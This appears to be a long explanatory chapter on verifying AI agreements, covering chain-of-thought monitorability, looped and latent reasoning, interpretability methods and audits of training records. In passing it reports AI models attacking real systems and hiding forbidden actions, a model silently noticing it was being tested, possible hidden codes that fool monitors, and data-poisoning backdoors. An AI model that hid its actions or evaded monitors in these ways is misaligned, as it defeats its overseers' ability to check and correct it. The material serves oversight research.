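The rule has been hard to keep. During some of its reinforcement learning, OpenAI accidentally let the AI graders that scored the model see its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that this hadn't damaged monitorability, and an outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with its analysis. Anthropic made the same mistake with models including Claude Opus 4.6. Both companies wanted to avoid grading the reasoning, and customers would have had no way to find out that they had graded it.

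Following the rule perfectly might not be enough. Pachocki points out that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and a developer has to supervise many of those messages. Private reasoning is therefore becoming harder to separate from public output. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that monitorability can also suffer when a reward fails to capture what the developer wanted, so a company could lose it even if no grader ever saw the reasoning.

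There is also a reasonable case against an absolute rule, because some researchers think that grading the steps of a model's reasoning could make it reason more safely. Korbak and colleagues thought this plausible, though far from clear, and would accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in behaviour. However, developers would be judging that improvement partly from evidence that the grading had made less reliable.

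### What latent reasoning offers, and what giving it up would cost

In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra used recurrent depth, which means looping activations through the same layers. 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese press explainer, describes the appeal of this design. According to a 2025 Google paper, a model that loops through k layers L times performs nearly as well on many reasoning tasks as an ordinary model with k × L layers, but stores only k layers of weights.

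Running 20 layers three times takes as much arithmetic as running 60 layers once, so looping saves arithmetic only if the model then writes less. In an invented example, a 20-layer model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, which takes 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 layer passes. A looped version that runs the layers three times and writes 500 tokens takes 500 × 60 = 30,000. A developer who gave up looping would need a third more computation per answer. If looping had shortened the text only to 1,000 tokens, the looped version would have taken 60,000 passes, more than the original model.

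An ordinary 60-layer model would have the same opaque depth as the looped one, so a ban on looping would target the wrong thing. Looping is still a concern because it lets developers increase depth without adding weights. In an ordinary model, each extra layer adds weights that take up memory on expensive chips, which has kept growth in depth slow. Raschka, an AI researcher, questions in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) whether looping has much to do with hidden reasoning at all.

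The length of a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to how many loops the model runs. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two small open models at different numbers of loops on eight kinds of task. On most tasks, the models wrote about as much with eight loops as with four. To find out the number of loops, an inspector would have to look at how the developer runs the model.

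Full latent reasoning would offer more, because a model could carry out thousands of steps without turning any of them into words. The depth figures also rise into the millions with this approach. Nobody has published what a leading model would gain from it, so we don't know how much capability developers give up by avoiding it. Forgoing moderate depth may sacrifice almost no capability today, since OpenAI says it limited looping in Astra to keep the reasoning legible and still released one of the strongest models in the world.

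Before Pachocki's statement, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the reported design seemed to cross one of the industry's few red lines. Other critics told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might copy and extend the technique. This fear is a good argument for a shared limit, since a company that gives up a cheaper design loses business unless its competitors give it up too. If Pachocki is right, a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would require no change from OpenAI. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so nobody outside the company can turn "within a factor of two" into a number and check it.

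### How the reasoning text differs from telemetry

Builders produce both missile telemetry and a model's written reasoning for their own use. Engineers can encrypt telemetry without affecting the missile's flight, but written reasoning is part of what makes the model work, so a developer can't simply remove it without losing ability on hard problems. In this respect, the reasoning is the more robust kind of evidence.

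Unlike a missile's accelerometer, a model's reasoning text can change under pressure for better results. Training adjusts the weights that produce the text along with everything else, so the text can drift without anyone deciding to conceal anything. It may still look like English, so a reader may not notice that it has stopped being informative. Under SALT II's encryption rule, a listener could at least tell that a channel was encrypted.

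A duty to keep reasoning readable would therefore need a list of required evidence, like the one in START I. An agreement could set a maximum opaque depth and have inspectors check the design against that limit before training. It could forbid graders from seeing the reasoning and require developers to record what each grader received. After training, auditors could run monitorability tests on the raw text under confidentiality.

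*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a way to report the results. It treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with a monitor that catches the harm, and assigns an indicator to each. If several indicators fail, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first broke down. This would be more useful to a regulator than a single score, which could fall because the model had changed or because the monitor was too weak.

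Developers could still train a model to do well on known tests, so auditors would have to keep some tests secret. They would also need a way to respond if results got worse from one model to the next. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer who sees monitorability fall during training might go back to an earlier saved version. This works only if the decline shows up before the company depends on the new model. Pachocki hopes to slow the decline by studying how different training objectives interact, and to supplement the written reasoning with monitors that read a model's activations directly.

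## Neural networks built to be interpretable

SALT II could ban the SS-16's third stage and the device that aimed its reentry vehicle because engineers design each part of a missile, and both governments knew what those parts did. Developers of a neural network choose its architecture, data and training procedure, but training sets its billions of weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a dense web of connections that people can't easily decipher. An agreement can't ban the part of a model that plans deception, because even the developer couldn't identify that part.

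Most interpretability research tries to explain models after training. Each neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on an activation. In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network holds more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers often deal with this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then studying those features.

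The second network only approximates the first. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the general objection to such approximations in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matches a model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. This is a bigger problem for verification than for ordinary use, because the cases an inspector cares about are rare and might well be in the 10%. Rudin proposed constraining the model from the start so that people can read it directly.

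### Forcing most weights to zero

The most thorough attempt to build an interpretable language model came from OpenAI in November 2025. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero. A neuron with only a few working connections can't easily spread a concept over many places, so the researchers expected each concept to be represented in just one or two.

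The researchers limited the number of nonzero weights during training. After every update, the program kept the same fraction of weights in each table, choosing the largest, and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. Training began with no weights set to zero, and the limit tightened over the first half, which worked better than starting sparse. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also limited activations, allowing about a quarter of them to be nonzero at once.

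To find out whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they looked for the circuit, the smallest set of parts that could still do it. They gave an on-off switch to every neuron and every channel carrying information between layers, then trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few parts on as possible. Switching a part off froze it at its average value over ordinary code, rather than at zero, so it carried no information about the case at hand. The target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of about e^(−0.15), or 86%.

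The simplest task was closing a string. In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this has 12 parts and nine connections, and it works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active on either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
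3. A positive signal makes the model write a double mark, and a negative one makes it write a single mark.

The model could still do the task with everything outside the circuit switched off. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged its performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers also compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across the tasks. The models needed to be equally accurate because a weaker model might have had simpler circuits just by doing less.

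The string circuit is simpler than most, though. The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and spent about a working day on each, partly to remove parts that the automatic search had left in. On their charts, the average circuit has hundreds or thousands of connections. Even the string circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them, and the others presumably do something else on other code.

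A second circuit shows more clearly why this might matter to an inspector. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list sits inside another list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average is high enough. With an invented cutoff of 0.15, a simple list of ten tokens has one open bracket and an average of 0.10, so the model writes one closing bracket. A nested list of ten tokens has two open brackets and an average of 0.20, so the model writes two. But a nested list of 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so the model should get it wrong and write only one. It should also get a simple list wrong if a comment above it contains a stray open bracket.

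Gao and colleagues found both errors. The long-list error also appeared in dense models of similar ability, whose inner workings nobody had examined. An inspector who read only the model's answers on short lists would have concluded that it could count brackets.

### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues compared models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. At a given overall size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, probably because a wider model has more possible places for its connections. Longer training also improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger, a drawback for a company that would want to train for as long as its budget allowed.

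The researchers also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 175 billion weights.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better methods could remove some of this waste, such as neurons that never become active. Some of the rest comes from the chips. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its fast matrix circuits, which work on solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion on everything else. The fast circuits can't process scattered nonzero weights efficiently, so even if a sparse model needed no more operations than a dense one, it would take about 16 times as long to run on that chip (989 ÷ 60). Custom chips could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think they could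 never close it, because routing each weight separately takes up space that a chip built for dense models would use for arithmetic. They don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

Sparsity is easy to verify. An inspector who has the weights can count the zeros in minutes, and a developer can't fake them without changing the model. Like SALT II's limit on silo volume, it is a simple measurement used as a proxy for something harder to observe. Here the proxy is for whether people understand the model, and it is imperfect because a sparse model can still be very hard to understand.

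A 2026 follow-up paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, examined individual weights across the full range of training data, because a circuit describes what a part does on one task and the same part may do something else on other text. A language model wrote a short account of when a given weight mattered, and the researchers checked the account against data not used to write it. In two sparse models, 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights had accounts that passed, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense models. This is a real improvement, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no explanation that passed the test.

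Gao and colleagues also tried to get some of the benefit without the extra computation, by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. At each layer they added a bridge, a pair of simple conversions between the two models' activations, and trained the sparse model so that the computation could start in one model and finish in the other. They then found the part of the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, flipped it, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one was correct. A similar experiment on a different task worked less well.

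These were four-layer models, and the researchers call the results preliminary. For large models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, instead of trying to explain everything. An inspector would then face Rudin's objection again, because the sparse model would be separate from the model in use.

### Building the concepts in

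In an older approach, researchers decide in advance which concepts a model must use. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their image models first predicted a set of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then worked out the answer from those concepts alone. A user could see which concepts led to a mistake and correct them. The best of these models identified bird species correctly in about 80% of photographs, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary model. The approach did slightly better than an ordinary model at grading arthritis from knee X-rays.

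Information unrelated to the concepts can still pass through the bottleneck, because each concept score is a number between zero and one and the later steps can use its exact value. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. An inspector reading "wing colour: 0.73" might not know that the 0.73 partly encodes the shape of the beak.

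Language models need more concepts than anyone can list. For text generation, *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Chung-En Sun and colleagues, therefore added an unlabelled channel beside the labelled one and trained the model to keep the labelled concepts out of the unlabelled channel. On text classification, which didn't need this channel, their models were about as accurate as ordinary ones and sometimes better.

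In February 2026 Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights and built-in concepts. The developers labelled about 33,000 of these concepts, and the model found about 100,000 more in training. The rest of the computation goes through a remainder channel. The company reports that the concepts account for more than 84% of what goes into predicting each token. It also reports that the model has roughly 90% of the ability of existing models, with less training data. Differences in data and training affect that comparison, so it is only a loose estimate of how much the concept layer reduces ability. The 16% or so that the concepts don't account for is a bigger problem for verification, because undeclared behaviour could go through it.

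Another option is to change how neurons compute their outputs and let training determine which concepts they represent. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Anthropic researchers replaced a transformer's activation function with one that made strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. The share of neurons that people could explain at a glance rose from 35% to 60%, with little or no loss in performance. But the researchers suspected that the change had made some concepts easier to read partly by hiding others. If regulators rewarded readable neurons, developers would have an incentive to make neurons readable even if doing so hid other concepts.

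### Must interpretability cost accuracy?

In a 2019 article, Rudin called it a myth that accurate models have to be opaque. One of her main examples was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than a hundred facts about a person. Rudin's group found a rule that used only age, sex and number of previous offences and predicted arrests within two years about as accurately on records from a Florida county. She argued more broadly that when many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple.

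The argument is strong for data like this, in which each column already means something and there is a limit to how well anyone can predict the outcome. In language, by contrast, a single token means little by itself, and models have kept improving for years as they have grown. There may well be a transparent model that writes code as well as GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't help a developer who can't afford to find it.

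Still, Gao and colleagues' results don't refute Rudin. At a fixed number of nonzero weights, their wider models were more accurate and easier to interpret. Within the range they tested, a developer could use more computation to make a model more interpretable without giving up accuracy. The objection is to how much computation this takes.

A result from image recognition is closer to what Rudin predicted. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. He added architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Learning and interpretability improved together, although an image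 classifier has a much narrower job than a language model.

### Ordinary networks may be easier to read than researchers thought

That result was part of a larger argument in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which proposed that ordinary networks had been fairly readable all along and that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata's group treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". They estimated that about 90% of the poles had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. They could not explain the other 2% to 4%. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, on its most generous measure.

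Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what counts as a single job. One neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who looked only at the text that activates it, without having watched it develop, might see two unrelated triggers instead of one.

Work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Meta Llama model adds the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel of John the evangelist, so activations that look unrelated have the same effect. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer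 of the sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of ordinary neurons could be as small as those made of sparse-autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control how a model handled one grammar task.

Goodfire's technical paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they measured raised its loss by only 2.9%, so most of the work at any moment seemed to rest on a small minority. A pseudonymous group then checked whether this held for other models. As inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reported, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9% fell as models grew, but the number rose in every family of dense models they tested:

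| Model family | Smallest and largest size (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These findings can all be true, because each neuron may be fairly easy to describe even when the full account of how the network handles a single token is too long for any person to read. AI systems could read it instead, as they already do in Goodfire's work, but an inspector would then have to trust those systems.

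The neuron findings are good news for inspectors, but they weaken the case for building interpretability in. If ordinary networks are already this legible, developers have much less reason to accept a hundredfold cost for sparse ones. The findings don't cover the connections between neurons, though. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why these are hard to read even when the concepts are clear. A network represents many concepts in a limited number of channels, so two concepts that never occur together can still have a large weight linking them. A person reading the weights would see a connection that the model never uses.

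### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, ten days after Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's work, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team was moving away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how networks work. The team now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing internally when it acted.

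Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither team claims that full explanation is impossible, and Lindsey says it has proven difficult. But regulators should not plan on receiving a complete blueprint of a leading model soon.

Anthropic finds translating activations into text the most promising replacement. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in text and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried most of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method showed cases in which the model represented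 that it was being tested but didn't mention it in its text. Monitors based on such tools now run in Anthropic's production systems, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Two cooperating models could in principle settle on a private code that looked like English, much as a concept score can encode the shape of a beak. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training and confirmed their main findings by other methods, so this doesn't seem to have happened on any large scale. Those results don't rule it out where a developer wants it to happen.

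### What an explanation has to predict

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found, using standard statistics, that parts of its brain seemed to respond. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that many interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In Zlotnick's terms, an explanation that would look just as good for an untrained network has a likelihood ratio of 1. An inspector should therefore run the same method on a randomised copy of the model and see whether the explanations get worse.

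An explanation should also predict something that its authors haven't already seen. The bracket circuit implied that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons in a similar way. Given only a neuron's description, another AI model could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. When they switched a neuron off and used its description to simulate it, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired.

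Ninety-five percent accuracy is too low for an alarm. Suppose the alarm is right 95% of the time both on passages about some dangerous subject and on everything else. In a million passages, 100 of them dangerous, it would catch 95 and raise about 50,000 false alarms. Telling dangerous passages from random text is also much easier than telling a plan to attack a network from advice on defending one.

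The text that researchers test on also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) notes that the field set out to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary web pages may be little help in understanding an agent working unsupervised for two days. Gao and colleagues concede a related weakness in their sparse circuits, which give the right result when irrelevant parts are fixed at their average values but fail the strictest test, in which those parts can take any value they normally take.

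Explaining single behaviours can show that a mechanism is present, but it is much harder to show that one is absent, and most of what a treaty would need to verify is absence. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. If 2% of the poles can't be explained, that leaves roughly 65,000. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 neurons to control a grammar task, so the unexplained part could hold hundreds of circuits of that size. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and a dangerous ability probably needs more neurons than grammar does. Even so, high average coverage can't rule out a small unexplained mechanism.

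*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of how an internal check can still expose a false claim that a model lacks something. Some developers use "unlearning" methods to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. An outsider who only asked the model questions would have thought it didn't know the answers.

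A fair way to judge such checks is to plant a behaviour in a model and see whether investigators find it. Shone and Dunlap's neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models, and AI agents using Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions did better than agents without them on a benchmark built around a deliberately misaligned model. Planting behaviours also lets researchers measure how often a method misses, which most interpretability results don't show. For example, investigators might find nine of ten planted behaviours and raise a false alarm on 3% of clean models. If they then found nothing in a new model, an observer who had put the chance of a hidden behaviour at 20% could lower it to about 2.5%. That holds only if behaviours that training produces by accident are as easy to find as planted ones, and they may not be.

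## Records that let others check how a model was trained

Even good interpretability tools can't settle most claims about how a developer made a model. A company may say that it left dangerous material out of the training data, or that its graders never saw the model's reasoning. Nobody can work backwards from the weights to those choices. To check such claims, an outsider needs the run's training record, including the random seeds, which are the starting numbers from which the program generates all its random choices.

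### What the record has to contain

Training proceeds in steps, one for each batch of data. To repeat a step, a checker needs the batch, the code, the settings and the complete state of the program just before the step.

The state of a training run includes more than the model's weights. Common training programs keep two running averages for every weight, which affect how far the weight moves next. They also track their position in the data and in the sequence of random numbers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn in *ReplayAudit* that saving only the weights is not enough, because losing any of the other items can change the rest of the run.

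Reinforcement learning needs a longer record, covering the tasks, the model's attempts, the material each grader received and the scores it gave. When OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally let graders see their models' reasoning, a record like this would have let an outside checker find the mistake.

A developer has to plan all this before the run, partly because programs normally overwrite old states, but mainly because it must commit to the record before anyone knows how the run will end. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers commit to their settings and data at the start, with the chips themselves logging the fingerprint. A developer that has done this can't pick a more respectable dataset after the weights are finished.

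Four months later, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tied the random seed to the data. Their program takes the fingerprint of every item in the dataset, joins these to a short number that the developer chooses, and uses the fingerprint of the result as the seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which the data appear. Changing one letter in one document produces a different seed and an unrelated order. A checker who has the fingerprints can recompute the seed and confirm that the reported order follows from it.

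The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model writes much of its own training data. A developer could still commit in advance to the tasks and graders, and then to each batch of attempts before training on it, but Choi and colleagues left open how to get a strong guarantee. This is a serious gap now that so much of the progress in leading models comes from reinforcement learning.

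### Checking a sample

Rerunning a whole training run would cost as much as the original. A government that did this for every model would need to spend as much on computation as all AI developers combined, as Choi and colleagues point out. So the checker reruns a sample:

1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the data, code, settings and seeds.
2. During training, it regularly saves the complete state and adds a fingerprint to a chain. Each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can alter an early entry without changing all the later ones.
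3. When the run ends, the developer publishes the last fingerprint, which seals the chain.
4. Only then does the checker choose segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two saved states.
5. The developer hands over the starting state and the data for each chosen segment. The checker confirms that they match the fingerprints, reruns the segment and compares the result with the next saved state.

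The last three steps must happen in that order, because a developer that knew in advance which segments the checker would choose could do only those properly. Xia and colleagues propose taking the random numbers from a public service that issues a new one at fixed times, so that neither side can predict or influence the choice, but their prototype generated the numbers locally.

As with sampled answers from a deployed model, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, where f is the share of segments that are false and k is the number the checker reruns. If 1% of the segments are false and the checker reruns 300, the chance is again about 95%.

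The formula does not depend on the length of the run, which helps anyone checking very long runs. The table below shows how many segments a checker would have to rerun in a run of 10,000. Its figures assume that the checker never draws the same segment twice, which matters once the sample is a large part of the run.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one | Share of the run to repeat |
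|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 30 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 300 | 3% |
| 10 | about 2,600 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

Rerunning a sample of a training run is a good way to check bulk claims, such as the total computation used or the main sources of data, but a poor way to show that something small is absent. Verifying warhead limits is similar, in that a high limit is much easier to verify than a total ban. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points can be enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A checker who reran 3% of the run would almost certainly miss them.

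Short runs are also harder to check with little computation. Xia and colleagues studied fine-tuning, in which a company further trains an existing model for a client. If ten of 200 steps are false and the checker samples ten, the chance of catching at least one is about 41%. In a test on a model with seven billion weights, they planted three false entries in a 100-step run, and a random sample of ten steps exposed one of them. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

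A checker can try to improve the odds of catching a deviation by sampling more heavily from steps where the developer's reported measurements look unusual. In tests, this cut audit time by 49% or 67% for one kind of planted deviation, depending on how many steps were affected. For another kind, the unusual-looking steps were the wrong ones to check, and the audit took 38% longer. A checker would not know in advance which kind to expect, so some of the sample should always be purely random.

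Choi and colleagues propose a test that takes less computation and needs no retraining. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the gap is usually widest right after the training. For each segment of training, the checker measures this gap on about 1% of the reported data. If the gap is missing, the saved state probably didn't come from training on that data, and the segment is worth rerunning. They estimate that the test takes about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. In models of up to a billion weights, the effect was clearer in larger models, though it weakened near the end of training. The test can't reveal extra data that the developer never reported, because the checker doesn't have that data to test.

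### Why honest reruns come out differently

An honest rerun of the training normally gives a different result, though these checks assume it gives the same one. Computers round after each addition, so the order of adding matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first and then the 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that varies with the type of chip and the way the work is divided. The differences are tiny, but they feed into every later step, so two honest runs drift apart.

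Shavit expected checkers to accept any result close enough to the reported one. But a tight tolerance produces false alarms about honest developers and a loose one misses small undeclared changes, so it is better to remove the noise that makes the results differ.

A deterministic run gives identical results each time on the same equipment. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, although it can cut training speed by up to 37.9%. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, made their whole training system deterministic. Xia and colleagues found that determinism slowed their seven-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts, whereas taking fingerprints and saving states added less than 1%. They reran 2,100 steps on models of seven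 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit. A checker would need the same type of chip and the same software to repeat a run this way, which could be difficult if the developer had designed its own chips.

Gensyn has removed that restriction for its small model, Open-1B. Its software fixes the order of every addition and applies the same rounding rules everywhere, which holds powerful chips to the limits of the weakest ones. Anyone can rerun a step of Open-1B's training on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary computer processor or an Apple laptop and get an identical result. Gensyn published the pretraining data, the code, a saved state for every 100 steps and a fingerprint for every step. One machine couldn't repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. If enough took part, they would cover the entire run and catch the small deviations that sampling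 can miss.

Open-1B has only 1.6 billion weights, and training it took 29.5 days on 48 chips. The reproducible software ran at about a fifth of the speed of a well-optimised ordinary system. Because of this slowdown, Gensyn used roughly a tenth as much training data as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and Open-1B scores worse. The arithmetic library is also proprietary, which seems inconsistent with the project's aim of letting people check a model's training instead of trusting its developer.

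### Storing the states

Saved states take up a lot of space, but the cost of storing them is probably manageable. If a model has a trillion weights and each needs 12 bytes, including the running averages, one state takes up 12 terabytes. Saving a state every ten steps of a 100,000-step run would produce 10,000 states, or 120 petabytes. At an assumed $20 a terabyte, storage would cost $2.4 million, which is small next to the likely cost of such a run.

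Saving every 100 steps would cut the cost to $240,000, but each check would then cover ten times as much training. If 1% of the run were false and the false steps were consecutive, the checker would have to repeat about 26% of the run instead of 3%. Rerunning that much would cost far more than saving often. Theft may be the larger worry, since the developer has to guard thousands of saved states and the late ones are nearly as valuable as the finished model.

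### Runs that nobody declared

Even a perfect record of one training run doesn't show whether the developer carried out another that it did not disclose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report from the RAND research institute, therefore splits verification into confirming that chips were used as the developer declared and confirming that there were no undeclared uses.

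Shavit proposed a way to connect chips to training records. At random moments, each chip would take a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a record of the training that led to each fingerprint. A fingerprint without a record would be evidence of a hidden run. Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to examine 232,000 chips a year out of ten million to catch any run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days with 90% probability. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

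The estimated number of inspections would rise with more or faster chips and fall with a higher threshold. Inspectors would also need a complete list of who owned which chips, and many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features.

For the list of owners, Shavit drew on a case study by Mauricio Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could watch their key machines by continuous video, much as they do at plants that produce nuclear fuel. Baker concluded more broadly that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than those nuclear arms control had handled. That preparation included finding secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and building a partial system early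 that governments could complete quickly if they came to want it.

The 2025 RAND report, led by Baker, describes six sources of evidence that could each work largely independently: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sensors complement the training record because a rerun shows roughly how much computing the declared work should have taken, while the meters measure how much electricity the data centre used. A large gap between the two needs an explanation. Baker and colleagues concede that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies, but whistleblower programmes could start fairly soon.

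Harack and colleagues also expected the technical parts to take years of work, which researchers have since started. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that flow in and out of a group of chips, as raw evidence for checking declared work and finding undeclared work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the technical options for enforcing such agreements, but doesn't cover consumer chips or the legal and commercial obstacles.

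### Checking without seeing the secrets

Training data, code and settings are among AI companies' most closely guarded secrets. This secrecy wasn't a problem for Xia and colleagues, because the client in their scenario supplies the data and may look at everything. It is a much bigger problem between competitors or rival governments.

Before Harack and colleagues proposed their jointly checked facility, Shavit suggested a similar one, a "trusted cluster" of chips with no connection to the outside world. The developer first hands over only the fingerprints of its files. It then loads the files themselves into the cluster, which checks them against the fingerprints, reruns the chosen segments of training and reports whether they passed. The same cluster could search the data for banned material or test the finished model. The two sides would have to agree on hardware that can reproduce the developer's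 training.

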